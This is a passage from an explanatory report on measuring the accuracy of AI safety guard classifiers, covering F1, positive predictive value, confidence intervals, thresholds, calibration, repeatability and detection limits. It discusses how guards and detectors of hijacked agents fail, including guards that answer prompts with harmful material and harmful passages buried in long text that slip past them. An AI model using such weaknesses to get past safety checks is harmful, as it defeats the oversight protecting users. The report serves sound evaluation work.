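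The guard's sensitivity was 80.6% on HarmBench and 83.1% on StrongREJECT, which consist of plainly harmful requests. It was only 20.2% on RealToxicityPrompts, which supplies nearly three quarters of the harmful items. A supplied policy narrower than "anything Perspective scores above 0.5" would produce this pattern. In *CourtGuard*, the same 20-billion-parameter model averaged 82% accuracy across eight test sets, though those sets were small and concerned the safety of replies.

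Policy mismatch may not explain everything. The guard caught only 36.3% of the BeaverTails items, which have human labels, and its accuracy on a BeaverTails sample in *CourtGuard* was only 57%. OpenAI itself expects conventional classifiers trained on thousands of examples to do better on their particular task. Publishing the prompts and rerunning the test with a policy that matches the labels would show how much of the result is due to the mismatch rather than the guard. Until someone does that, the 24.9% is weak evidence of how the guard would perform under the homework service's own rules.

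## Measuring accuracy, thresholds and uncertainty

Once the policy and the reference labels are fixed, a developer can run the guard on a test set and count its hits, misses and false alarms. The results should include sensitivity and specificity for each category of harm, the counts behind them, an interval that allows for chance, and the threshold. For the homework service's policy, they might look like this (the numbers are invented, the threshold is 0.5, and brackets hold 95% intervals):

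| Category | Harmful items flagged | Sensitivity | Harmless items on the same subject let through | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 380 of 400 | 95% (92–97%) | 970 of 1,000 | 97% (96–98%) |
| Weapons and drugs | 270 of 300 | 90% (86–93%) | 900 of 1,000 | 90% (88–92%) |
| Bullying | 140 of 200 | 70% (63–76%) | 990 of 1,000 | 99% (98–99%) |
| Self-harm | 18 of 20 | 90% (70–97%) | 985 of 1,000 | 98.5% (98–99%) |

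The guard's overall sensitivity is 88%. An adopter who saw only that figure wouldn't know that the guard misses three in ten bullying messages, or that the self-harm result is based on 20 items. Separate results matter just as much for harmless items. This guard wrongly flags one in ten innocent questions about chemicals and weapons, a rate that an average over all schoolwork would understate.

### Why one F1 score is not enough

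Many guard papers lead with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. In terms of counts, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

*CHILLGuard* (2026), a paper on a Chinese-language guard, reasonably prefers F1 to accuracy because accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. A guard that flagged nothing would correctly classify 99% of the homework service's messages, but its F1 would be 0.

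However, very different guards can have the same F1. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, one guard might catch 800 harmful items and raise 200 false alarms, so its sensitivity and positive predictive value are both 80%. Another might catch 950 and raise about 427 false alarms, for a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 69%. Both have an F1 of about 0.80, but their false-alarm rates are 20% and 43%. At the homework service, they would wrongly flag about 19,800 and 42,300 messages a day.

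Real guards with similar F1 scores can also differ in how often they flag harmless prompts. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, in *Safety Reconstructed*. Averaged over six datasets, LLaDA-Guard had an F1 of 84.9 (out of 100) and WildGuard had 84.8. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12% and WildGuard 23%.

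F1 also changes with the mix of items in the test set. If only 1% of items were harmful, the two guards that tied at 0.80 would score about 0.07 and 0.04. A guard that flags everything scores 0.67 on a half-harmful set and 1 on a set with no harmless items. A September 2026 guide from the software company Red Hat includes a one-line program that always answers "BLOCK" and gets a perfect score on a harmful-only test. Such tests are common, and seven of the 19 benchmark groups in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) contain no harmless items.

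Developers calculate F1 in different ways, too. On one test, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports 0.852 for the harmful class alone and 0.866 for the average of the harmful and harmless classes. *Exstill* (2026) uses a "best mode" for guards with a middle verdict, such as Qwen3Guard. It scores each benchmark twice, counting "controversial" once as unsafe and once as safe, and keeps the better result. An adopter has to choose how to count "controversial" before seeing the answers, so the guard may never reach the published average in use.

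### Positive predictive value and prevalence

As the first day's counts for the homework service showed, few flags are right when harmful messages are rare. The formula for positive predictive value (PPV) is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose the homework service finds a guard with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, which is better than the 95% in the earlier example. In 100,000 messages, it would produce these results:

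| Prevalence | Harmful messages | Hits | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 7% | 7,000 | 6,300 | 1,860 | 77% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

Only 1% of the service's own messages are harmful, so more than two in three flags would be wrong. Catching every harmful message would raise the guard's positive predictive value only to 34%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 48%.

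The 7% row is close to the prevalence in some datasets of real messages. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reports that about 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, which come from users of a public chatbot demo, are toxic. The share is 7.2% in the Taiwanese data behind *TWGuard* (2026). Even a test on natural traffic can therefore make a guard's flags look far more reliable than they would be in a school.

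In Red Hat's guide, a small guard classifier tested on a roughly balanced set of prompt injections and ordinary prompts had a sensitivity of 82.3%, a specificity of 97.7% and a positive predictive value of 97.9%. At 1% prevalence, the formula gives a positive predictive value of about 27% for the same sensitivity and specificity.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines a related kind of classifier, which looks for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. Its audit of 11 evaluations found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and that none of the evaluations varied this share. One of the paper's own detectors scored well on a common measure, AUROC, with a value of 0.879. This means that a randomly chosen attacked session had an 87.9% chance of scoring higher than a randomly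 chosen clean one. But if 2% of sessions were attacked, only 7.6% of the detector's alerts would be right, or about one in 13.

The type of harmless content also mattered. When Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, the positive predictive value ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, even though prevalence stayed at 2%. A homework service could see a similar shift in a week when every history class studies the Holocaust. Specificity for several kinds of harmless content is therefore the most useful thing a developer can publish, because adopters can use it to estimate their own positive predictive value.

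### Confidence intervals and sample size

A guard that catches 90 of 100 harmful items has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but another 100 items would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval is a good choice for proportions:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

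Here p is the measured proportion, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The same 90% can mean very different things:

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

A simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is misleading when a guard makes no mistakes in a test. If the guard catches all 100 of the cases it should flag, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the guard can never miss. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 96% to 100%.

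A developer needs many harmful test items to show that a guard rarely misses. If a guard's true miss rate were 1%, the chance of no misses in n harmful items would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. To show a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the developer therefore needs at least 299 harmful items and no misses. If the guard misses one, the developer needs 473 items. These numbers apply to each category separately, so a policy with ten categories needs about 3,000 harmful items.

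To find those 299 harmful items in ordinary traffic, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 messages at 1% prevalence, or about three million if the category made up one message in 10,000. Developers therefore usually collect or write harmful items on purpose. The resulting set can measure sensitivity if the items resemble real ones, but its positive predictive value doesn't apply to other traffic.

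Measuring the false-alarm rate also requires a large sample, because a small error in the rate can affect many messages. XSTest, a widely used test of over-blocking, has 250 safe prompts. If a guard wrongly flagged five of them, its false-alarm rate would be 2%, with an interval from 0.9% to 4.6%. For the homework service, that range means about 850 to 4,550 false alarms a day. At a sensitivity of 90%, the positive predictive value could be anywhere from 17% to 51%.

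These intervals assume the items are independent. Rewording ten messages ten times each produces a hundred test items, but they carry much less information than a hundred separate messages. The intervals also don't account for errors in the reference labels.

A "±" in a guard paper may measure variation between training runs rather than uncertainty from the choice of test items. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports an average F1 of 82.90 ± 0.26 for a small guard called LeanGuard, where 0.26 is the standard deviation over three training runs. To estimate the uncertainty from the choice of test items for F1 and other figures that have no simple formula for it, a developer can use a bootstrap, as Abbasi and colleagues did. They redrew the test set at random 2,000 times, allowing items to repeat, recalculated the figure each time and reported the range that covers the middle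 95% of results.

### Threshold curves

Sensitivity and specificity describe a guard at one threshold. If the guard returns a score, the developer can calculate both at every possible threshold and plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold moves the guard along this curve, towards more hits and false alarms. AUROC is the area under the curve.

The default threshold of 0.5 can make a good guard look poor. On ToxicChat, Lek and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was the best of 13 guards at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, as measured by the area under the curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity. But at the default threshold its F1 was only 69, against 78 for LLaDA-Guard, which ranked prompts less well. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found that F1 peaked at a threshold of around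 0.1 for both ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3. An adopter shouldn't simply copy that value, because the peak depends on the prevalence of harmful content in the benchmark.

The area under a curve can mislead in the other direction. It averages over every threshold, including many that no adopter would use, so sensitivity at a fixed, low false-alarm rate is a more practical measure. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, trained a version of Llama-3-8B as a guard and measured this with and without a written chain of reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning improved overall accuracy. At the default threshold, the reasoning version had an average sensitivity of 76.9% and a false-alarm rate of 15.3%. When the researchers raised the threshold to keep false alarms at or below 1%, its sensitivity fell to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% for the version without reasoning.

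If those averages held at the homework service and false alarms were limited to 990 a day, the reasoning version would catch 138 of the 1,000 harmful messages and the other version would catch 400. Chegini and colleagues attribute the difference to overconfidence. As the model reasons, its scores move towards 0 or 1 even when it is wrong. In one case, the score of a harmless message rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. Mistakes then get the same scores as correct flags, so no threshold can separate them. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found an extreme case in a reasoning guard for text and images, where 99.8% of the scores were at 0 or 1.

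Some guards provide no score. *Poly-Guard* (2025) lists Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail among the commercial services that don't, and therefore reports only sensitivity, false-alarm rate and F1. A buyer of such a service gets only the one point on the curve that the seller chose.

A threshold set on a small sample may also miss its target. Suppose a developer picks the score that only 1% of its harmless test messages exceed. According to *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), the true false-alarm rate exceeds the target by at most √(ln(40)/2m) with 95% confidence, where m is the number of harmless messages. This limit is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 messages and 0.4 points for 100,000. The formula covers the worst case, and the actual excess is usually much smaller. Still, the developer should choose the threshold on one set of messages and measure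 the false-alarm rate on another.

### Choosing a threshold from the cost of errors

An adopter can choose a point on the curve by deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Suppose a guard offers the homework service three thresholds:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Misses a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96% | 6% | 40 | 5,940 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2% | 100 | 1,980 |
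| 0.9 | 75% | 0.3% | 250 | 297 |

If one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the best threshold is 0.5. With that weighting, the daily errors are equivalent to 40 × 20 + 5,940 = 6,740 false alarms at the lowest threshold, 3,980 at 0.5 and 5,297 at the highest.

The service needs only a rough estimate of how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one miss. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 prevents 150 misses and adds 1,683 false alarms, or about 11 for each miss prevented. Lowering it again to 0.3 prevents another 60 misses but adds another 3,960 false alarms, or 66 for each. So 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds if preventing a miss is worth between about 11 and 66 false alarms. Staff may well agree on that range even if they can't agree on an exact number.

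The ratio can differ by category. Missing a message that encourages self-harm is much worse than missing an insult, so the service could set a lower threshold for self-harm. This works only if the guard gives a separate score for each category and the developer publishes a curve for each.

### Calibration

A guard's scores are calibrated if they match how often content is harmful. Of messages that score about 0.8, for example, about 80% should be harmful. Some papers also call a threshold "calibrated" if it produces a chosen false-alarm rate. A guard with badly calibrated scores can still have a threshold that does this. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) separates the two meanings.

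The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts items into bins by the guard's confidence in its verdict, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were correct:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a guard model has an average confidence of 98% on 800 items and classifies 90% of them correctly. On another 200 items, its average confidence is 70% and it classifies 65% correctly. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.074, or 7.4%.

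*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for replies (MD-Judge). Most guards were overconfident, with most verdicts at 90% confidence or higher. Jailbreaks made calibration worse. On one set of adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

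Newer guards are somewhat better on average but still vary widely between datasets. These are some of the results from Lek and colleagues, whose own guard comes first:

| Guard | Average ECE | Best dataset | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% | 27.1% |
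| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8% | 3.3% | 65.4% |

Unfamiliar kinds of input cause larger calibration errors. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested public guards on records of AI agents at work and on policies supplied by the user. Every guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30% on at least one of three benchmarks.

For the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 4.5%, while Lek and colleagues report 28.8%. The most likely reason for the difference is how they treated the guard's middle verdict, "controversial". Lek and colleagues used Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which counts it as unsafe, and Pham and colleagues may have counted it as safe. A calibration figure is hard to interpret unless the developer explains how it turned the guard's output into a probability.

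Temperature scaling is a common remedy for poorly calibrated scores. It divides the model's raw outputs for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant, which makes scores less extreme without changing any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. Na used it to reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) of ResponseGuard, a guard that gives its verdict without reasoning, from 4.3% to 1.5%. When Liu and colleagues chose the constant on one dataset and applied it to others, WildGuard's average ECE for prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%. An adopter that wants calibrated scores should therefore expect to choose the constant using its own labelled messages.

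A model that is perfectly calibrated on a test set won't stay calibrated on traffic with a different proportion of harmful messages. Suppose half of a test set is harmful, and 80% of the messages that score 0.8 are harmful, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 1% of traffic is harmful, harmful messages are 99 times rarer relative to harmless ones, so the odds fall to 4 to 99. If harmful and harmless messages each otherwise resemble those in the test set, only about 4% of the messages that score 0.8 will be harmful.

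This affects a popular shortcut for choosing a threshold. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on computer security alerts, gives the formula:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. This is correct when the guard's scores are true probabilities, because at that point the expected harm from letting a message through equals the expected harm from flagging it. But if the guard was calibrated on a half-harmful test set, the homework service would need a threshold of about 0.83 for the same effect. A threshold of 0.05 would flag far too many harmless messages.

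ECE also can't replace sensitivity and specificity. If 1% of homework messages were harmful, a guard that gave every message a 1% chance of being harmful would be perfectly calibrated and catch nothing. Calibration matters most when an adopter treats uncertain cases differently. When Na had ResponseGuard abstain on the least confident half of cases, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

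### Whether sensitivity should come first

The benchmark of 14 guards described earlier puts sensitivity first. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, recommends the same for products such as clinical tools and child-safety systems, where a single miss may be unacceptable. The homework service seems to be such a product, because a pupil whose chemistry question is wrongly blocked can ask a member of staff, but self-harm instructions that the guard misses could cause irreversible harm.

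Chegini and colleagues argue for limiting false alarms first. A guard that wrongly flags 10% of harmless requests could drive people away from a service, and they say practical systems often need a rate below 1%. At the homework service, a 10% rate would block 9,900 harmless questions a day. Some pupils would probably move to a chatbot with no guard, and staff who review thousands of mistaken flags may start to overlook the real ones. A harmful prompt that the guard misses doesn't always lead to harm, because the main model may refuse to answer it.

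Artificial Analysis says the choice depends on the product, and recommends prioritizing specificity for social platforms, consumer chat and creative tools. That is sensible but too coarse for a service whose policy covers both self-harm and bullying. The homework service could require high sensitivity for self-harm and respond to flags mildly, such as by showing a helpline number next to the answer. For bullying, where a flag means withholding the answer, it could prioritize limiting false alarms.

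Some adopters will want to set a minimum for both sensitivity and positive predictive value. *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a children's video service that requires at least 80% and 60% respectively for violence. This is stricter than it sounds. If 1% of videos were violent, a guard with 80% sensitivity would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% or lower. Adopters should do this calculation before setting such a requirement, since there may be no guard that meets it.

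Even an adopter that cares mostly about misses should compare guards' sensitivities at the same false-alarm rate. In the benchmark of 14 guards, Nemotron Safety caught fewer harmful items than Qwen Guard but also raised fewer false alarms. If its threshold were lowered until it raised as many false alarms as Qwen Guard, it might catch more harmful items.

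## Testing repeatability and the detection limit

Sensitivity and specificity usually come from running a guard once over a test set. A single run doesn't show whether the guard would give the same verdicts again, or how mild or deeply buried harmful content must be before the guard misses it. A developer needs separate tests for these.

### Why the same message can get different verdicts

If the adopter sets a language-model guard's "temperature" above zero, the software picks a verdict partly at random, favoring verdicts with higher scores. A message near the threshold may pass on one attempt and not on the next. At temperature zero, the software always picks the verdict with the highest score.

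Even then, verdicts can vary, because computers round numbers as they calculate and the order in which a graphics processor adds them affects the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that language models' output at temperature zero varied with the type and number of processors and with the batch size (the number of requests handled together). Using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones reduced the variation.

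The adopter's choices can also affect the results, including the template (the standard text placed around each message before the guard reads it), the software that runs the model, and quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. If the guard runs on someone else's servers, the model itself may also change. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) warns that providers may update a model without changing its version name.

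*Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) measured several of these effects on small classifiers of sentiment, topic and emotion. The classifiers reproduced their scores exactly when no setting changed. Changing the batch size altered none of 226,104 labels with 32-bit numbers, but with a 16-bit format it moved the probabilities for one text by 56.7 percentage points.

Larger changes in setup had larger effects. Kasa and colleagues replaced classifiers running on a graphics processor with 8-bit versions running on an ordinary processor. About 2% of labels changed for classifiers that predict the label as the next word, as many guards do. For a less common design, which compares how probable the text is under each label, an average of 5.6% of labels changed, and 39% changed in the worst case.

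With one kind of 8-bit arithmetic, the result for one text depended even on the other texts in its batch, because the software chose one rounding scale for the whole batch. The verdict on a pupil's text could then depend on what other pupils typed at the same moment. Fixing the scale in advance removes this effect.

### Measuring disagreement

To measure repeatability, a developer fixes every setting, scores each test item several times and counts how often the verdicts differ. If a guard flags an item in k of n runs, the chance that two of those runs disagree is:

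disagreement = 2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1))

If an item is flagged in 9 of 10 runs, 20% of the pairs of runs disagree. The repeat-disagreement rate is the average of this percentage over all items. Some papers instead give the share of items whose verdict changed at least once, which tends to rise with the number of runs. The two kinds of figure can differ a lot. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model's repeated votes on the safety of fixed replies were not unanimous for 1.33% of the replies, but on average only 0.35% of the votes on a reply went against the majority.

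The developer then changes one setting at a time and compares the verdicts with those from the original settings. For 1,000 items, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Setting changed | Verdicts changed | Unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None (a second run) | 2 | 0 |
| Serving software | 6 | 0 |
| 4-bit weights | 24 | 1 |
| Template | 31 | 12 |
| Next model version | 58 | 0 |

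The table counts changed verdicts because they don't always change accuracy. If 12 of the 24 verdicts that changed with 4-bit weights went from right to wrong and the other 12 from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same. The "none" row shows how many of the changes in any other row are probably noise.

These counts depend on which items are tested. Kasa and colleagues found that rounding changed labels only when the two leading labels were nearly tied, so a test set of blatant threats and ordinary algebra questions would make almost any guard look stable. A developer should include plenty of borderline items and report them separately. An adopter can save work by rerunning only the texts with the closest scores under the original settings. In one of Kasa and colleagues' tests, rerunning the closest 22% caught all 44 changed labels.

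### Published repeat rates

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, sent the same test items to several systems two more times. Jev, the decision model described earlier, changed its decision on 1.0% of moderation items and on none of the emails in a phishing test. Llama Guard 3, which took only the phishing test, never changed its verdict. Five general-purpose language models changed theirs on 4.0% to 8.6% of items. Part of this gap may come from the setup, because they ran Llama Guard 3 on their own hardware but reached the five language models through a commercial relay.

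*Agent Skills in the Wild* used a language model at temperature zero to look for security problems in add-ons for AI agents. The model still changed its verdict on 11 of 200 add-ons between runs, and on 18 when the prompt wording changed. Seven add-ons were in both groups, when about one would be expected by chance. This suggests that a small set of borderline items is sensitive to any disturbance.

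Overall results may barely change even when individual verdicts do. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes on which of two replies was safer when the test was rerun at temperature zero, while the models' overall win rates stayed within 1%. That stability may be enough for ranking models, but a pupil at the homework service gets an individual verdict. If the guard flags a harmful message at random half the time, a pupil who sends it twice has a 75% chance of getting it through at least once.

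### Outputs that contain no verdict

Guards that write their verdicts as text sometimes answer the prompt instead of classifying it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts and found this problem in two of them, Nemotron-Safety-8B (13.6% of responses) and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (11.1%). Some of the answers contained harmful material, such as scripts for manipulating people. The percentages are approximate because Young searched automatically for long, conversational responses and checked only a sample by hand.

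As Young argues, this failure can turn a safety tool into a source of harmful content, but only if users see what the guard writes, and a service normally needs only the verdict. The more common danger is that the service's software finds no verdict and applies a default that nobody has thought about. Suppose the homework service's guard gives no usable verdict on 2% of both harmful and harmless messages. Each day, letting these messages through by default would leave about 20 harmful ones unchecked, while blocking them would stop about 1,980 harmless ones.

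The test script behind *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* recorded a failed call to the judge as "safe" by default, which the paper acknowledges could make models look safer than they are. The script didn't save the number of failures, so nobody can correct the results. A developer should therefore report unusable outputs separately and state how it counted them when calculating sensitivity and specificity.

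### Young's test of seven templates

Young also ran five of the guards with seven templates each. Six came from particular guard models and one was a minimal generic template. The table shows accuracy on all 1,445 prompts:

| Guard | Own template | Lowest | Highest | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 |
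| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.2% | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.4% | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 63.2% | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 |

ShieldGemma-2B would get about 300 more prompts wrong with the generic template than with the best one. None of the five guards did best with its developer's recommended template, but that template is still the sensible default, since the developer's published results presumably rely on it.

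The smallest ranges may be mostly noise. Young ran each prompt once per template, at a temperature of 0.1, and did not repeat any template to measure how much accuracy varies between identical runs. Young's main test also used prompts specific to each guard, and its results for these five guards differ from the "own template" column by 0.1 to 0.8 points. If both tests used the same templates, rerunning a guard can change its accuracy by nearly as much as Qwen3Guard-8B's whole range.

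For Nemotron-Safety-8B, 13% to 21% of outputs in the template test had no readable verdict. Some of its 6.8-point range may therefore come from Young's software failing to read the answers, rather than from changes in the guard's verdicts.

Stability across templates is worth measuring for its own sake, but it can't replace a test on new data. Young suggests that this stability may indicate how well a guard handles unfamiliar prompts. The study's results don't fit that idea well, because Qwen3Guard-8B was the most stable guard but lost the most accuracy on newly written prompts.

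### Quantised guards

Some developers release a quantised guard themselves. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes shrinking a guard from 2.1 GB to 0.5 GB, mostly by storing its weights in 4 bits. The developers continued training the model with the rounding applied so it could adapt. They rounded the large embedding layer without this extra training and report that accuracy was largely unaffected.

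This evidence covers one guard and one careful method. An adopter that compresses a guard with a standard tool, or downloads a copy that a stranger has compressed, may skip the extra training. General quality scores are a poor check on the result. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) found chat models that kept acceptable quality scores after quantisation but became materially worse at refusing harmful requests.

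Chat models do a different job from guards, and the classifiers that Kasa and colleagues tested were small and unrelated to safety. There is little published evidence on how many of a guard's verdicts change under quantisation. A developer could easily supply it by running the original and compressed versions on the same items and publishing the number of changed verdicts in each category. Until then, an adopter should treat a quantised guard as a modified product and test it again.

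### How laboratories find a detection limit

For yes/no tests, laboratories can study repeatability and the detection limit in the same experiment. A sample with plenty of the target substance tests positive every time, and a sample with none should nearly always test negative. At concentrations in between, repeats can give different results. Westgard and Westgard (2021), in *Validation of Performance of Qualitative Tests*, describe this range by the concentrations at which 5%, 50% and 95% of repeats are positive, called C5, C50 and C95. C95 can serve as the detection limit.

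To find these points, the laboratory tests several concentrations 20 to 40 times each and plots the share of positive results against concentration, which forms an S-shaped curve. If the true rate is 95%, anything from 17 to 20 positives in 20 repeats is normal, so a small experiment gives only a rough estimate of the limit.

Tests that produce a numerical reading use a different calculation. The laboratory repeatedly measures a blank sample and a weak positive one, then calculates:

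limit of blank = mean of blank + 1.65 × standard deviation of blank

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.65 × standard deviation of weak positive

If readings are normally distributed, 5% of blanks read above the limit of blank, and 95% of samples at the limit of detection read above it.

The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) publishes standards for both approaches. EP12, the standard for yes/no tests, is in its third edition, *Evaluation of Qualitative, Binary Output Examination Performance* (Budd and De Vore, 2023), which covers C5 and C95 separately from sensitivity and specificity. EP17, the standard for detection limits, is in its second edition, *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures* (Pierson-Perry, Vaks and colleagues, 2012), which CLSI reaffirmed in 2017. According to CLSI's *Evaluation of Detection Capability Implementation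 Guide*, test developers should follow the full standard to establish a limit. The guide's own shorter procedure involves testing a small number of samples repeatedly over a few days.

A low detection limit doesn't guarantee high sensitivity. Westgard and Westgard give the example of COVID-19 PCR tests, which can detect tiny amounts of the virus but still miss infected patients if the swab collects a poor specimen. Guards can have the opposite problem. The guard described earlier catches blatant threats but misses a threat deep in an essay.

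The laboratory method needs one change for guards, because running a guard on the same message 40 times at fixed settings may produce 40 identical verdicts, which are little help in estimating its detection limit. The developer should instead test many different items at each level and report the share that the guard flags. The limit then depends on the items chosen, so the developer should publish them or describe them precisely.

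### Grading harm by severity

One kind of detection limit is the mildest harmful content that a guard still flags reliably. Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, built a test for this with 988 chatbot replies on subjects such as weapons, self-harm and privacy. People assigned severity levels using written criteria for each subject. For a request about making bombs, level 1 might be a discussion of how terrorists have used them, level 2 a general outline of the process, level 3 detailed steps, and level 4 a practical plan with links to suppliers. The table shows the share of replies that each model flagged:

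| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 8.5% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 65.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| MD-Judge 7B | 17.2% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| ShieldGemma 7B | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| BingoGuard 8B | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

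By the laboratories' 95% standard, BingoGuard's detection limit is level 3, and the other six models don't reach the standard at any level. BingoGuard had an advantage because its training data came from the same process as the test. Its lead over ShieldGemma at level 3 is also small enough to be due to chance.

The low figures for level 1 may not be failures. Yin and colleagues note that other policies may treat such replies as safe, and they left level 1 out of BingoGuard's training for the safe/unsafe decision because it hurt results on other benchmarks. The homework service, for example, would want a history pupil to get the level 1 answer about terrorism. A developer therefore has to state the level at which its policy starts to prohibit replies before anyone can judge a detection limit.

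The severity levels are imprecise. Agreement between labellers on a sample of 200 replies had a kappa of 0.53. Detection also doesn't always rise with severity, as a blood test's detection rate should rise with the concentration of a substance. Llama Guard 2 flagged fewer level 4 replies than level 3 replies. Yin and colleagues suspect that gaps in training data explain such reversals. The developer has to test every level, because a good result at one level doesn't guarantee good results above it.

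Raising the threshold to ignore mild content is unlikely to work well if the guard's scores don't track severity. In this test, Llama Guard 3's average "unsafe" score for the harmful replies was above 0.9 at all four levels.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *FlexGuard*. They graded prompts and replies into five tiers, from benign to extreme, and compared three policies that drew the line between safe and unsafe at different tiers. Even with a threshold chosen separately for each policy, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loosest policy than under the strictest.

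Part of that drop comes from the test's design. Half the items are benign and the other tiers are equal in size, so the share that counts as harmful falls from 50% under the strictest policy to 25% under the loosest. If a guard had 90% sensitivity and specificity under both policies, its F1 would still fall from 0.90 to 0.82, or about 9%. Detection rates for each tier would show how much of the remaining drop is a real weakness.

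### Harmful passages in longer text

The other kind of detection limit is the amount of harmless text that can surround a harmful passage before the guard misses it. Suppose a developer takes 100 harmful items, places each in increasing amounts of harmless text, and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Words of surrounding text | Items detected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 of 100 | 93–99% |
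| 500 | 96 of 100 | 90–98% |
| 2,000 | 85 of 100 | 77–91% |
| 8,000 | 60 of 100 | 50–69% |

The 95% limit lies between 500 and 2,000 words. The upper end is fairly certain because even the top of the interval at 2,000 words is below 95%. The lower end is less certain because the true rate at 500 words could be as low as 90%. If the guard kept detecting 96% at 500 words, the developer would need about 1,800 items to show that the true rate exceeds 95%. If it detected 98%, about 200 items would be enough.

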